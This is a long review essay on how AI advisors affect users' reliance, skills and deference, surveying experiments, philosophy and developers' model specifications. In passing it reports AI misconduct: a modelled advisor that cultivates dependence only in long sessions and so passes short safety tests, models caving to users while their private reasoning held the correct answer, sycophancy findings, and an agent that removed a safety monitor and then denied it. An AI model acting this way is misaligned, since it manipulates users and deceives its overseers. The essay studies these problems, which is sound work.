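A driver asks an AI for directions, finds they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later he follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of an advisor that can only talk. In the model, each round of advice can change how likely the person is to follow the next, so being free to ignore the advisor may not be enough to keep the person safe.

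Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. The rest of the time, they do what they would have done anyway. After each round,

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here δ is how fast reliance fades by itself, and η is how much the latest message builds it up. Messages that flatter or encourage dependence have a high η. With δ at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a person who follows 20% of the advice will follow 27% in the next round, because 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If η stays at 0.1, they follow just over half after seven rounds, and reliance levels off at two thirds. If the advisor then stops encouraging reliance, it takes about fourteen rounds to halve.

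Oberman asks when an advisor that earns approval in every round would cultivate reliance instead of simply answering. Cultivation lowers approval now and raises it later, so it is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain. Suppose a message that builds reliance loses the advisor 1 point of approval now and gains it 0.07 points in every later round. (These figures are invented and ignore the fading.) In a fifteen-round session, sending that message first gains only 0.98 points over the fourteen later rounds, so the advisor just answers. In a sixteen-round session it gains 1.05, and cultivation becomes worthwhile. The switch comes at the same point in Oberman's own example, where the advisor's best strategy includes cultivation in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones.

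If this is right, an advisor could pass a safety test made up of short conversations and still behave quite differently over a longer relationship. Persistent memory could have the same effect as a longer session, because it joins many short chats into one.

Oberman's model assumes an advisor that plans ahead. The post-training described earlier mostly rewards single replies, and an AI whose parameters stay fixed isn't rewarded for a particular user's approval over months. Training an AI on whether people keep coming back would be closer to Oberman's case. But an advisor might also build reliance without planning, if the replies that build it are the ones people immediately like best. Sharma and colleagues' ratings are tentative evidence of this. There would then be no threshold, and keeping sessions short would remove less of the problem than Oberman's model implies.

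It also assumes that use deepens reliance and that only time reduces it, so the driver cannot quickly lose trust after following wrong directions. Real people react to mistakes they can see, as the group with feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, so the assumption is most plausible for advice whose errors stay hidden.

Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a sycophantic, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Oracle requests, in which the user asks for a verdict, made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The trend over the three weeks was the same in all three groups, which suggests that flattery wasn't steadily increasing reliance. If it had been, the gap between the sycophantic and balanced groups should have widened. But three weeks may be too short to see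 this, and people who ask for a verdict don't necessarily follow it.

The model's most serious omission, which Oberman acknowledges, is that users can't draw their own conclusions from advice. A driver who hears "turn left here" may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route, but in the model he can only obey or carry on as before. This leaves out most of what makes a conversation worth having. Reliance in the model can also grow without becoming over-reliance. When the user with the hundred questions goes from following most of the advice to following all of it, her score rises from 82 to 85, even though she has lost power in Oberman's terms because she would do badly if the advisor turned against her.

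Finally, the model measures the driver's loss against what he could have done alone at the start. This assumes he can still do it, but he may have lost the ability after a year of not looking at the road signs.

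## What happens to the user's own reasoning afterwards?

When people reason with an AI advisor, their results reflect both their own ability and the advisor's, so the results don't show how well they could reason alone. Those results may improve even as their own ability declines. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI help tended to do worse at it without help (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people).

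To measure unaided performance (how well someone does on a task once the AI is gone), researchers have to decide at random who gets the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but those who asked may have been worse at puzzles to begin with. Researchers then have to remove the AI and set new problems, since people can repeat remembered answers. They should also wait before testing, which most experiments so far have not done. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) draws on an old distinction between performance (what people can do during practice) and learning (what survives a delay). Practice that feels hard often produces more lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly, so an AI that removes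 the difficulty may also remove some of the learning.

### Fifteen fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 adults worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

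The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions. In each, the final three problems gave these results:

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

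The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment, with 667 people, used an unaided pretest instead. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping could have been chance. The evidence that people solve fewer problems is therefore fairly consistent. The evidence that they give up more easily comes mostly from the reading experiment, which also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

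In the second experiment, results varied with the kind of help people asked for. Of those with the assistant, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The kind of help may not have caused this difference. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people without one, and help from the AI can't account for that gap. All the groups had done similarly on the pretest, but it had only three easy questions and probably missed other differences between people who chose different kinds of help.

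The gap could reflect missed practice rather than a lost ability. People without the assistant had just done 11 problems themselves and had seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. Someone who copied 11 answers missed that practice. Liu and colleagues also suspect that working alone may feel unreasonably slow after instant answers, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so the effect may have been gone by the next morning.

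### Spotting the next false story

A user is more likely to ask an AI advisor whether something she has read is true than to ask for help with fractions. The debunking conversations described earlier lowered people's belief in particular conspiracy theories, but that doesn't show that anyone learned to recognise new ones.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested this with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants did the following:

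1. They judged alone whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake.
2. They discussed each item with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the right answer, and then judged the item again.
3. They judged new items alone.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 points on average. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last, almost entirely because people got worse at recognising fakes.

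Judgments at the start of each session are a better measure of what people had learned than those at the end, when they had been through as many as 36 exchanges with the chatbot and may have been tired. Accuracy at the start showed no sign of improvement over the four weeks. It fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. No group did the task without AI, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused any of the decline or people simply got bored. About a quarter of participants (27%) grew more confident in the AI over the month, and some of them said by the end that it had taught them to tell true from false.

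People whose chatbot had asked them guiding questions were somewhat better at spotting new fakes afterwards. But they had also been better before talking to it, so the questions may not have caused the difference.

### Less time on the problem

Outside experiments, people choose how much to use AI and how much effort to save. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the consequences of these choices in ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They couldn't see who used AI, so they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that involve reading and adjusting a graph on the screen, which are much harder to give to a chatbot.

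In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In supervised placement tests, students' times on the two kinds of problem didn't diverge, although they should have if students had simply become quicker at word problems.

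They also seem to have remembered less. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have got 70% right would now get about 64%. On unsupervised tests, where students could use a chatbot, the odds rose by 85%. A change in teaching or in the student body would not easily explain both results. The 25% estimate is imprecise, though, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. The study times and test results also come from different sets of students, so the researchers can't tell whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who remembered less.

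*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in a county in central China to compare pupils who took up AI with those who never did. After six months of use, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Losses on the entrance exams for high school and college took about two years to reach their full size, 24% and 18% respectively, so a study that stopped after a few weeks would have missed most of these effects.

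Most of the harm to exam results was among the four fifths of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously fast. Users who spent as much time on homework as other pupils got about the same exam results as those pupils.

These losses are very large by the standards of education research, which is a reason for caution. Pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues have to assume that without it, users' scores would have changed in step with other pupils'. If some pupils turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school, the estimates count part of the effect of that lost interest as an effect of AI. The dates when pupils started using AI also come from a single survey, although teachers told pupils to check when they had registered their accounts.

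### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments found gains in unaided performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT. All the students then took a test without help, and returned a week later for another test and essay.

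Students who had been allowed to use AI while studying scored 7.2 points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56%. Some of the AI group broke the rules during that test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. On the test a week later, nobody broke the rules and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 points.

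Most of the students with AI asked it to explain things. Roughly half a dozen had it write for them, and their first essays were far better than those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote without AI, they had no advantage. Results from so few students can't prove much, but the pattern resembles the one in the Chinese homework data.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier trials in which students used AI and then took a test without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student in the middle of a class of 100 up about seven places. Study time may explain much of the difference between this gain and the losses in mathematics and in China, because AI could help people learn more per hour but leave them knowing less if they study for fewer hours. In the undergraduate experiment, both groups studied for the same time, and those using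 AI learned about a quarter more in the session. If learning is proportional to time, studying a fifth less would cancel that gain. The college students on ALEKS and the Chinese pupils both cut their study time by more than a quarter.

Whether the AI gives answers or hints also matters. The best-known trial, by Bastani and colleagues, involved about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Fan reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, prevented this harm. Students using it did 127% better in practice but showed no detectable gain over the no-AI group on the exam.

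Newer tutoring trials are more encouraging. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone, half of which used an AI tutor in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. The tutor asked guiding questions in about three quarters of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. After eight weeks, pupils in the classrooms with the tutor scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than pupils in the others. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote the tests. Teachers also planned every lesson and had pupils work in pairs, so the gain can't be credited to the tutor alone. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate school, gained about as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

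Testing whether hints themselves make the difference requires varying how people use the same AI, and Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this at random. In four, people who had to do more of the thinking scored higher afterwards. In the fifth, a tutor designed to guide students did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice on how to learn with AI led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Users may also be able to keep doing their own reasoning when the AI withholds nothing. In the game experiment, people who explained their thinking to the AI on at least 40% of their turns later did better without it than people who had never had it. However, they had chosen to explain themselves and may have been more thoughtful players anyway.

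Many trials find neither gain nor loss in users' own reasoning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which 75 randomly chosen students got early access to an AI system. They scored 2.6 points higher on homework than the other students. On an exam without AI, the two groups averaged 70.0 and 71.5, which is too close to show a difference.

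There is less evidence about adults who have left education. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when adults lost access to an AI after using it for a task, and a modest lasting benefit for the less educated, but it tested them immediately afterwards. In another experiment that Fan reviews, software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz about it. Fan would expect such differences, because using an existing skill is different from learning a new one. An engineer can have AI write routine code and still know how it works, but may never understand the code he was supposed to learn from if AI writes that too.

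### Skills for judging advice

We should separate the skills that advice replaces from the skills a person needs to judge it. A man choosing a mortgage can safely forget how to work out the monthly payments as long as the advisor stays available. But he still has to notice when the advisor has assumed a fixed interest rate and the bank is offering him a variable one. If he loses that skill, he is worse off even while he is using the advisor.

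*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives a good example of the second kind. Someone claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. A person needs no knowledge of physiology to notice that the trial tested the wrong people and to withhold judgment until someone tests the drink on adults who rarely exercise.

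The user with the hundred questions could sometimes tell that she was right and the advisor was wrong. If she loses that skill, her score drops from 93 to 85, even though the advisor hasn't changed. The drop would be smaller if the advisor made fewer mistakes.

The skills that an AI replaces often overlap with the skills needed to check its work. Somebody who has forgotten how fractions work won't notice that 5/6 − 1/3 can't come to more than 1. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a more serious case from several hospitals that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The AI replaces the skill of finding adenomas, but doctors need that skill to notice any that the AI misses. Other things changed over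 the same period, so the AI may not be the cause of the drop.

Much of the research tests users on fractions, essays and code, where a lower score may reflect the loss of a skill they can safely do without. Rani and colleagues came closest to testing the skill that matters most for using an advisor, but their study had no control group.

### What years of use might do

The longest delay before testing in the randomised trials that Fan reviews is 45 days. In that trial, 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test. The evidence for longer periods is observational, and the longest follow-up in any of these studies is 30 months, from Chinese school records.

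Even those records are little help in predicting the effects of ten years of use. For most of the period, few pupils used AI, and the earliest users had much weaker chatbots than today's. The exam loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by mid-2025, so pupils or their teachers may have been adapting. The records also can't show whether lost skills come back, because nobody took the AI away for a year to check. It will be hard to find a comparison group for future studies, because by June 2025 only a fifth of the pupils had never used AI, and they are probably unusual in other ways.

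The pupils were also taking exams. There is no such exam for an adult who has talked her decisions over with an advisor for years, so anyone measuring the effect on her reasoning would first have to decide how to score it.

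## How far should a person defer to an advisor that knows more?

If an AI advisor is right more often than its user, the user's own reasoning may seem only to add mistakes. The user with the hundred questions lost points by sometimes overruling her advisor.

An AI advisor can know far more than the person consulting it. AI models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and few people know as much as a good advisor about medicine, tax and tenancy law combined. But researchers can measure how often an advisor is right only on questions whose answers they can check. They know much less about how reliable it is when it advises on one person's circumstances, or when it gives its fortieth reply to someone who has made her hopes clear. Nobody has a set of correct answers for checking its advice about what she should value.

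### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He argued that if a layperson has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for believing something, she has good reason to believe it too. Working the matter out for herself could even be less rational, since she would do it worse.

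A person who defers to an expert still needs a good reason to trust that expert. Physicists can ask around about a colleague, and they know that a colleague who invents data could lose their career. An AI advisor has no career to lose, though the company behind it could lose customers.

Linda Zagzebski makes a stronger claim, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies to AI systems. Her view, called preemptionism, is that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons for and against a belief rather than be weighed alongside them. The argument starts from the authority's track record. Suppose a doctor is right about rashes more often than her patient is. Each time he adjusts her diagnosis to fit his own ideas, he may correct a mistake, but he is more likely to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. He will therefore hold more true beliefs about rashes if he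 sets his own reasons aside and accepts her diagnosis.

This conclusion also assumes that he can't tell which of his reasons are good. If he can tell that the only useful thing he knows about his rash is when he changed his washing powder, he would do best to mention that and defer on everything else.

Lange takes his definition of an authority from Christoph Jäger, a critic of preemptionism. An authority must actually be in a much better position than the person who defers, on that subject and at that time, and must be able and willing to help her find out what she wants to know. So an AI could be an authority on leukaemia for a retired neuroscientist but not for his oncologist. An advisor built to sell a product might not qualify, however much it knew, because it might not be willing to help in this way.

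### Weighing advice as evidence

Critics such as Jäger and Jennifer Lackey argue that people should treat an authority's judgement as strong evidence and weigh it together with everything else they know. Philosophers call this the total evidence view, and Lange defends a version of it for AI. Its most obvious advantage is that it lets laypeople use reasons the expert may lack.

Suppose a user consults an advisor that is right 95% of the time on questions like hers, so the odds are 19 to 1 that its answer is correct. She knows a fact that by itself would favour the opposite answer by 30 to 1. If the advisor hasn't taken this fact into account, and it is independent of the evidence the advisor used, the odds fall to 19 to 30. The answer is then only 39% likely to be right, and she should reject it. If the advisor has already taken her fact into account, the answer is still 95% likely to be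 right, and adjusting for the fact again would count it twice. If she thinks these two cases are equally likely, the answer is 67% likely to be right, and she should follow it with less confidence.

Lange worries that users will assume an AI has already considered their reasons, because its general success makes it look infallible. In a conversation, a user can state her reasons and ask for a new assessment, as Lange also suggests. This would settle much of the dispute between the two views, since the user could then defer. But it only works if the advisor gives her reasons the weight they deserve. Advisors also change their answers when a user merely insists, so if the advisor reverses itself, she can't easily tell whether it responded to her reasons or to her obvious wish for a different answer.

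Lange concludes that people should defer to a proven AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

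A preemptionist could accept most of this list. An AI that is biased or working outside its field isn't an authority on the question, and when two authorities disagree, a rule of replacing your reasons with the authority's doesn't determine which one to follow. Only the last condition lets the user's own view count against a qualified authority. It is also the easiest to abuse, because nearly everyone has private information and can easily overrate it. Joe Riley had forty years of unexplained illness that no research paper had covered. The rule might still have helped him, since his oncologist disagreed with the conclusion he drew from the AI tools, but he could also have used it to discount the oncologist.

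Lange also argues that weighing advice helps people keep their expertise, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. That is a good reason to practise, but it doesn't make the weighing more accurate. The argument also depends on people continuing to weigh advice well, and the fall in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas gives some reason to doubt that they will.

### How would a novice know?

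Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how somebody who knows little about a subject can tell who the expert is. He considered five kinds of evidence: the arguments that rival experts give, the opinions of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past record.

Much of this evidence is weaker for an AI advisor. Goldman thought a novice might judge an argument indirectly, by how well the speaker handles objections, but an AI can argue fluently for either side, as GPT-4o did about conspiracy theories. Goldman also warned that agreement among experts adds little if they all got their view from the same source, and different models learn from much of the same text. Test scores can serve as credentials, but many come from single questions asked neutrally.

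Goldman was more hopeful about judging experts by their past records, because a layperson can sometimes check a prediction that she could never have made. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse, anyone can see whether it happens. A correct prediction is evidence of the astronomer's skill in astronomy, but Perplexity's record on baseball fixtures gave Joe Riley little evidence of its skill with leukaemia.

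An AI advisor's answer can depend on what the user hopes is true, unlike an astronomer's prediction. Deferring improves a user's belief only when she is wrong and the advisor is right. A sycophantic advisor is least reliable when she has already told it something false, so its score on neutral questions overstates what she would gain by deferring to it after a month of arguing for her own theory. She has more reason to defer when she has asked a question without revealing what she thinks.

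Lackey's objection to preemptionism concerns people who have already chosen the wrong authority. If a woman in a cult lets its leader's judgement replace her own reasons, she has no way left to notice that he is wrong. A preemptionist can reply that her own reasons probably came from the cult too, so weighing them would not help her see that he is wrong either. That may be true of most of them, but she needs only a few reasons from elsewhere to notice his mistakes.

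Lange thinks this danger is greater with AI because it shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal a bad human authority. That description is out of date for chatbots, which often express doubt and can explain themselves at length. But the warning signs can still be missing when they matter. In SPINE, for example, models gave in to the user while their private reasoning still contained the correct position.

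In 2025, Lange judged that few AI systems qualified as authorities, and that narrow systems for reading medical images came closest. Models have since improved a great deal, but Lange also requires continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring, which a more capable model doesn't provide by itself.

### One advisor and millions of users

Deference can make every person in a group more accurate while making the group's decisions less accurate. Suppose 25 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of a single advisor that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90% because everyone is wrong whenever the advisor is.

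Real people's mistakes are never fully independent, so the loss would usually be smaller. The group could also avoid the loss if its members believed the advisor but voted according to their own judgement, though they would then have to keep forming their own judgements.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, has a related worry about how societies learn. He argues that life is becoming so complicated that people may be unable to act effectively without AI help, but that if they let an AI frame their choices, they may stop governing themselves. He compares such framing to a nudge, which steers people without removing any options, as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. This default may benefit most of them today but leave them less able to adapt when conditions change, because they have never had to think about pensions.

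Koralus argues that in science and in markets, many people respond separately to what they find, and this lets the system correct its mistakes without anyone in charge. If a centrally controlled AI framed most decisions, it would build one model of the world into all of them. People would have fewer chances to discover that the model was wrong.

Steering is harder to challenge when it is tailored to each person. People can argue in public about a health warning on a soft drink because they all see the same one, but if each person's AI steers them differently, they have no shared experience to argue about. Koralus would prefer AI that helps people inquire for themselves by asking good questions, as Socrates did.

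Much of this argument concerns an AI controlled centrally for its users' supposed benefit, and it has less force against an advisor that only answers questions. Koralus does point out that models trained on the same data can behave alike without any central plan. But Hardwig's physicists suggest another reply, which is that science is decentralised even though each scientist defers to others on nearly everything outside a narrow speciality. Science needs some people to test each claim and be free to publish what they find. A layperson who defers about vaccines doesn't harm this process as long as others keep testing vaccines.

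Socratic questions aren't always what a person needs, either. Bethany Crystal needed to be told to see a doctor immediately.

### Understanding and values

Jäger and others also object that someone who replaces her reasons with an authority's verdict gives up the basis for her belief and may get nothing in return. Lange gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features most influenced it. Even if the diagnosis is right, she has learned little that would help her with the next patient.

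A preemptionist can reply that she is free to keep thinking about the case and learning from it, as long as she doesn't base her belief on her own judgment. Nobody has time to understand everything, so she could save the effort for subjects where she will have to handle new cases herself. A chatbot can also explain its answer, which an imaging system may not be able to do. The explanation might not describe how the model reached the answer, but it is still useful if it is sound. A novice, though, will find it hard to tell whether it is.

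Koralus applies a similar point to whole societies. He borrows John Stuart Mill's contrast between "living truths", which people keep questioning, and "dead dogma". He doubts that the claims in textbooks would still count as knowledge, even if they happened to be correct, in a civilisation that had only inherited the books and instructors to teach from them.

The case for deference is weakest on questions of value. Suppose a man is deciding whether his mother should move into a care home. The advisor may know far more than he does about falls, costs and waiting lists, and he would be unwise to trust his hunches over its advice on those subjects. But he also has to decide how much her wish to stay at home should count against her safety. The track-record argument doesn't apply to that decision, because nobody has checked advisors' answers to such questions against an agreed list of right ones.

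Koralus, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang, adds that people partly discover their values by making decisions. If the man hands this decision over, he loses a chance to find out what matters to him. If he uses an AI for most of his decisions, it could gradually change the standards he uses to judge them, including the standards he uses to decide whether to keep using it.

Advice on values can still be useful. A good friend can often see that someone is being selfish before that person does, and an advisor might too. It could point out that each of the man's arguments about his mother's safety also suits his own convenience. He can check this against what he knows about himself, so he doesn't need to take the advisor's word for it.

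### What developers ask of their models

Developers have to decide how a model should treat a user who wants to be told what to think. Anthropic gives its position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have and is used in training them. Askell and Carlsmith accept that people can depend on an AI in a healthy way, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without being able to verify everything it tells them, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. This position is close to Hardwig's, but its conditions also bring in Goldman's question of how to tell which experts to trust.

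They also offer a more general test, which is whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and then there is nothing wrong with just supplying it. It is different if they have said they want to improve.

These standards can conflict. Riley would probably have endorsed his reliance on Perplexity, although his trust didn't fall when it made errors. Another man might have good reason to trust an advisor to write his romantic messages and still wish later that he had written them himself. People may also lack the information they need to reflect. In the study of complete chat histories, many participants didn't realise how much they used AI as an oracle until the researchers showed them.

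Askell and Carlsmith treat manipulation as a more serious wrong than encouraging dependence. Claude may influence people with evidence and good arguments, but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or misleading them with selected facts. It is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, or would expect the person to be upset on finding out. Askell and Carlsmith also ask Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to foster independent thinking, partly because it talks to so many people that even a slight push towards its own opinions could affect a whole society.

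Claude may still say that something is false, and may disagree with experts when it has good reason, as an advisor sometimes should. But if a patient already distrusts his oncologist, misplaced deference to Claude could do the most damage when Claude disagrees with the experts.

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ruled out using them to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. It also promised to maximise users' autonomy, which it linked to their ability to use and customise the tool as they needed. The chapter "Seek the truth together" asked the model to be objective, avoid pushing an agenda, and give honest feedback instead of flattery.

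OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec makes human agency one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An advisor that gives a user whatever verdict she asks for respects her freedom to use the tool as she likes, but may do little for her agency in this sense. The model should still be objective by default. A user can ask it to take a particular side, but it shouldn't assume she wants this just because it thinks she would like to hear it.

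Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage on reflection. If a person is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it later and help them think, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Askell and Carlsmith similarly tell Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, even though it also has to predict what they would endorse on reflection.

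Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that in many of the new examples every consideration supports the same answer, so neither the model nor the reader learns what to do in a difficult case. The angry email seems fairly easy, since most people would agree it is wise to pause before sending it. A harder case would be a woman who has asked for verdicts on her marriage for six months, says she is happier for it, and now asks for another. Giving her the verdict would be faithful to her intent, but concern for her agency is a reason to help her decide instead. Asking what she would want on reflection may not settle the question, because she has reflected and wants the verdict.

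He also describes new guidance on memory and context, under which the model should, when possible, work what it knows about a user into its replies silently or naturally. This makes the conversation smoother, but the user may be unable to tell how much the model has tailored an answer to her. Koralus raises a similar complaint about personalised steering.

### From the document to the reply

Neither company says that its models fully match these descriptions. Askell and Carlsmith warn that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. She adds that OpenAI had reported a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

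OpenAI made almost the same admission in the October 2025 version. It had reported in an earlier update that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of the previous May but still had much to improve. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow their developers' published specifications, also describes significant gaps. One of its examples is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it was too sycophantic.

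In FIGS, a more recent test, GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in about a quarter of the deliberately difficult conversations, long after OpenAI had told its models not to flatter users. These tests covered models released before the new Spec, so they can't show whether the latest guidance works.

Sycophancy leaves evidence in a transcript, but Askell and Carlsmith's condition that trust should respond to reliability is harder to test because it depends on users as well as on Claude. Researchers would have to find out whether people trust Claude less on the subjects where it is more often wrong.

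## What can the advisor and the user do to keep the conversation reliable?

People could match their trust to an advisor's reliability more easily if somebody told them how reliable it was. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using an old American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Participants read transcripts of five shows and picked the honest contestant in each. They then saw an AI's picks and could switch to them. The researchers selected from GPT-4's real guesses so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five shows.

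People who had the worst AI and didn't know its record overestimated it, and they did worse after seeing its picks than they had done alone. When the researchers told people how rarely this AI was right, they relied on it less and no longer did worse than they had alone. People with the best AI improved whether or not they knew its record. Knowing the record didn't help them improve more, because the AI was about as good as they expected.

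A general-purpose AI advisor has no single accuracy score to disclose, because its accuracy on tax questions differs from its accuracy on questions about rashes. Both may also fall after a user spends twenty turns arguing for her own answer.

The advisor can say how sure it is of each answer. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

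This only helps if the advisor expresses uncertainty where it is more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems, and that language models often sound confident by default. An advisor that hedged every answer equally would also discourage people from relying on its correct answers. In a long conversation, the user may remember a claim and forget the hedge. If a conclusion rests on three independent claims, each 80% likely, all three are true only about half the time, so the advisor should say how sure it is of the conclusion as well as of each step. Kim's participants answered separate questions, so the experiment couldn't test this.

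### Evidence, questions and the opposing case

An advisor can help a user avoid counting evidence twice by giving its evidence separately from its conclusion and saying where each piece came from. If it told the woman weighing a job offer that five of its seven points were her own, she would be less likely to mistake those five for a second opinion. The case for this practice is mostly theoretical. The practice could also backfire, because explanations can make people follow advice whether or not it is right, as they did in the used-car experiment. The advisor might do better to give the evidence and ask what the user makes of it before offering a conclusion.

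There is better evidence for asking the user for facts before advising. This made the advisor more accurate in the Fitbit trial, where the interviews took several turns. The questions take up the user's time, though, and in an emergency there may be no time for them. Questions meant to make users reason for themselves are a different remedy, and they had mixed results in the tutoring trials.

The advisor can also consider the opposite of what the user believes. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, gave models debatable yes-or-no questions followed by a hint about the answer, sometimes tentative and sometimes certain. They measured how much more often a model said yes when the hint favoured yes than when it favoured no. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some of them a little and made others worse. The researchers then gave the models ten worked examples of a procedure with these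 steps:

1. Identify what the user is suggesting.
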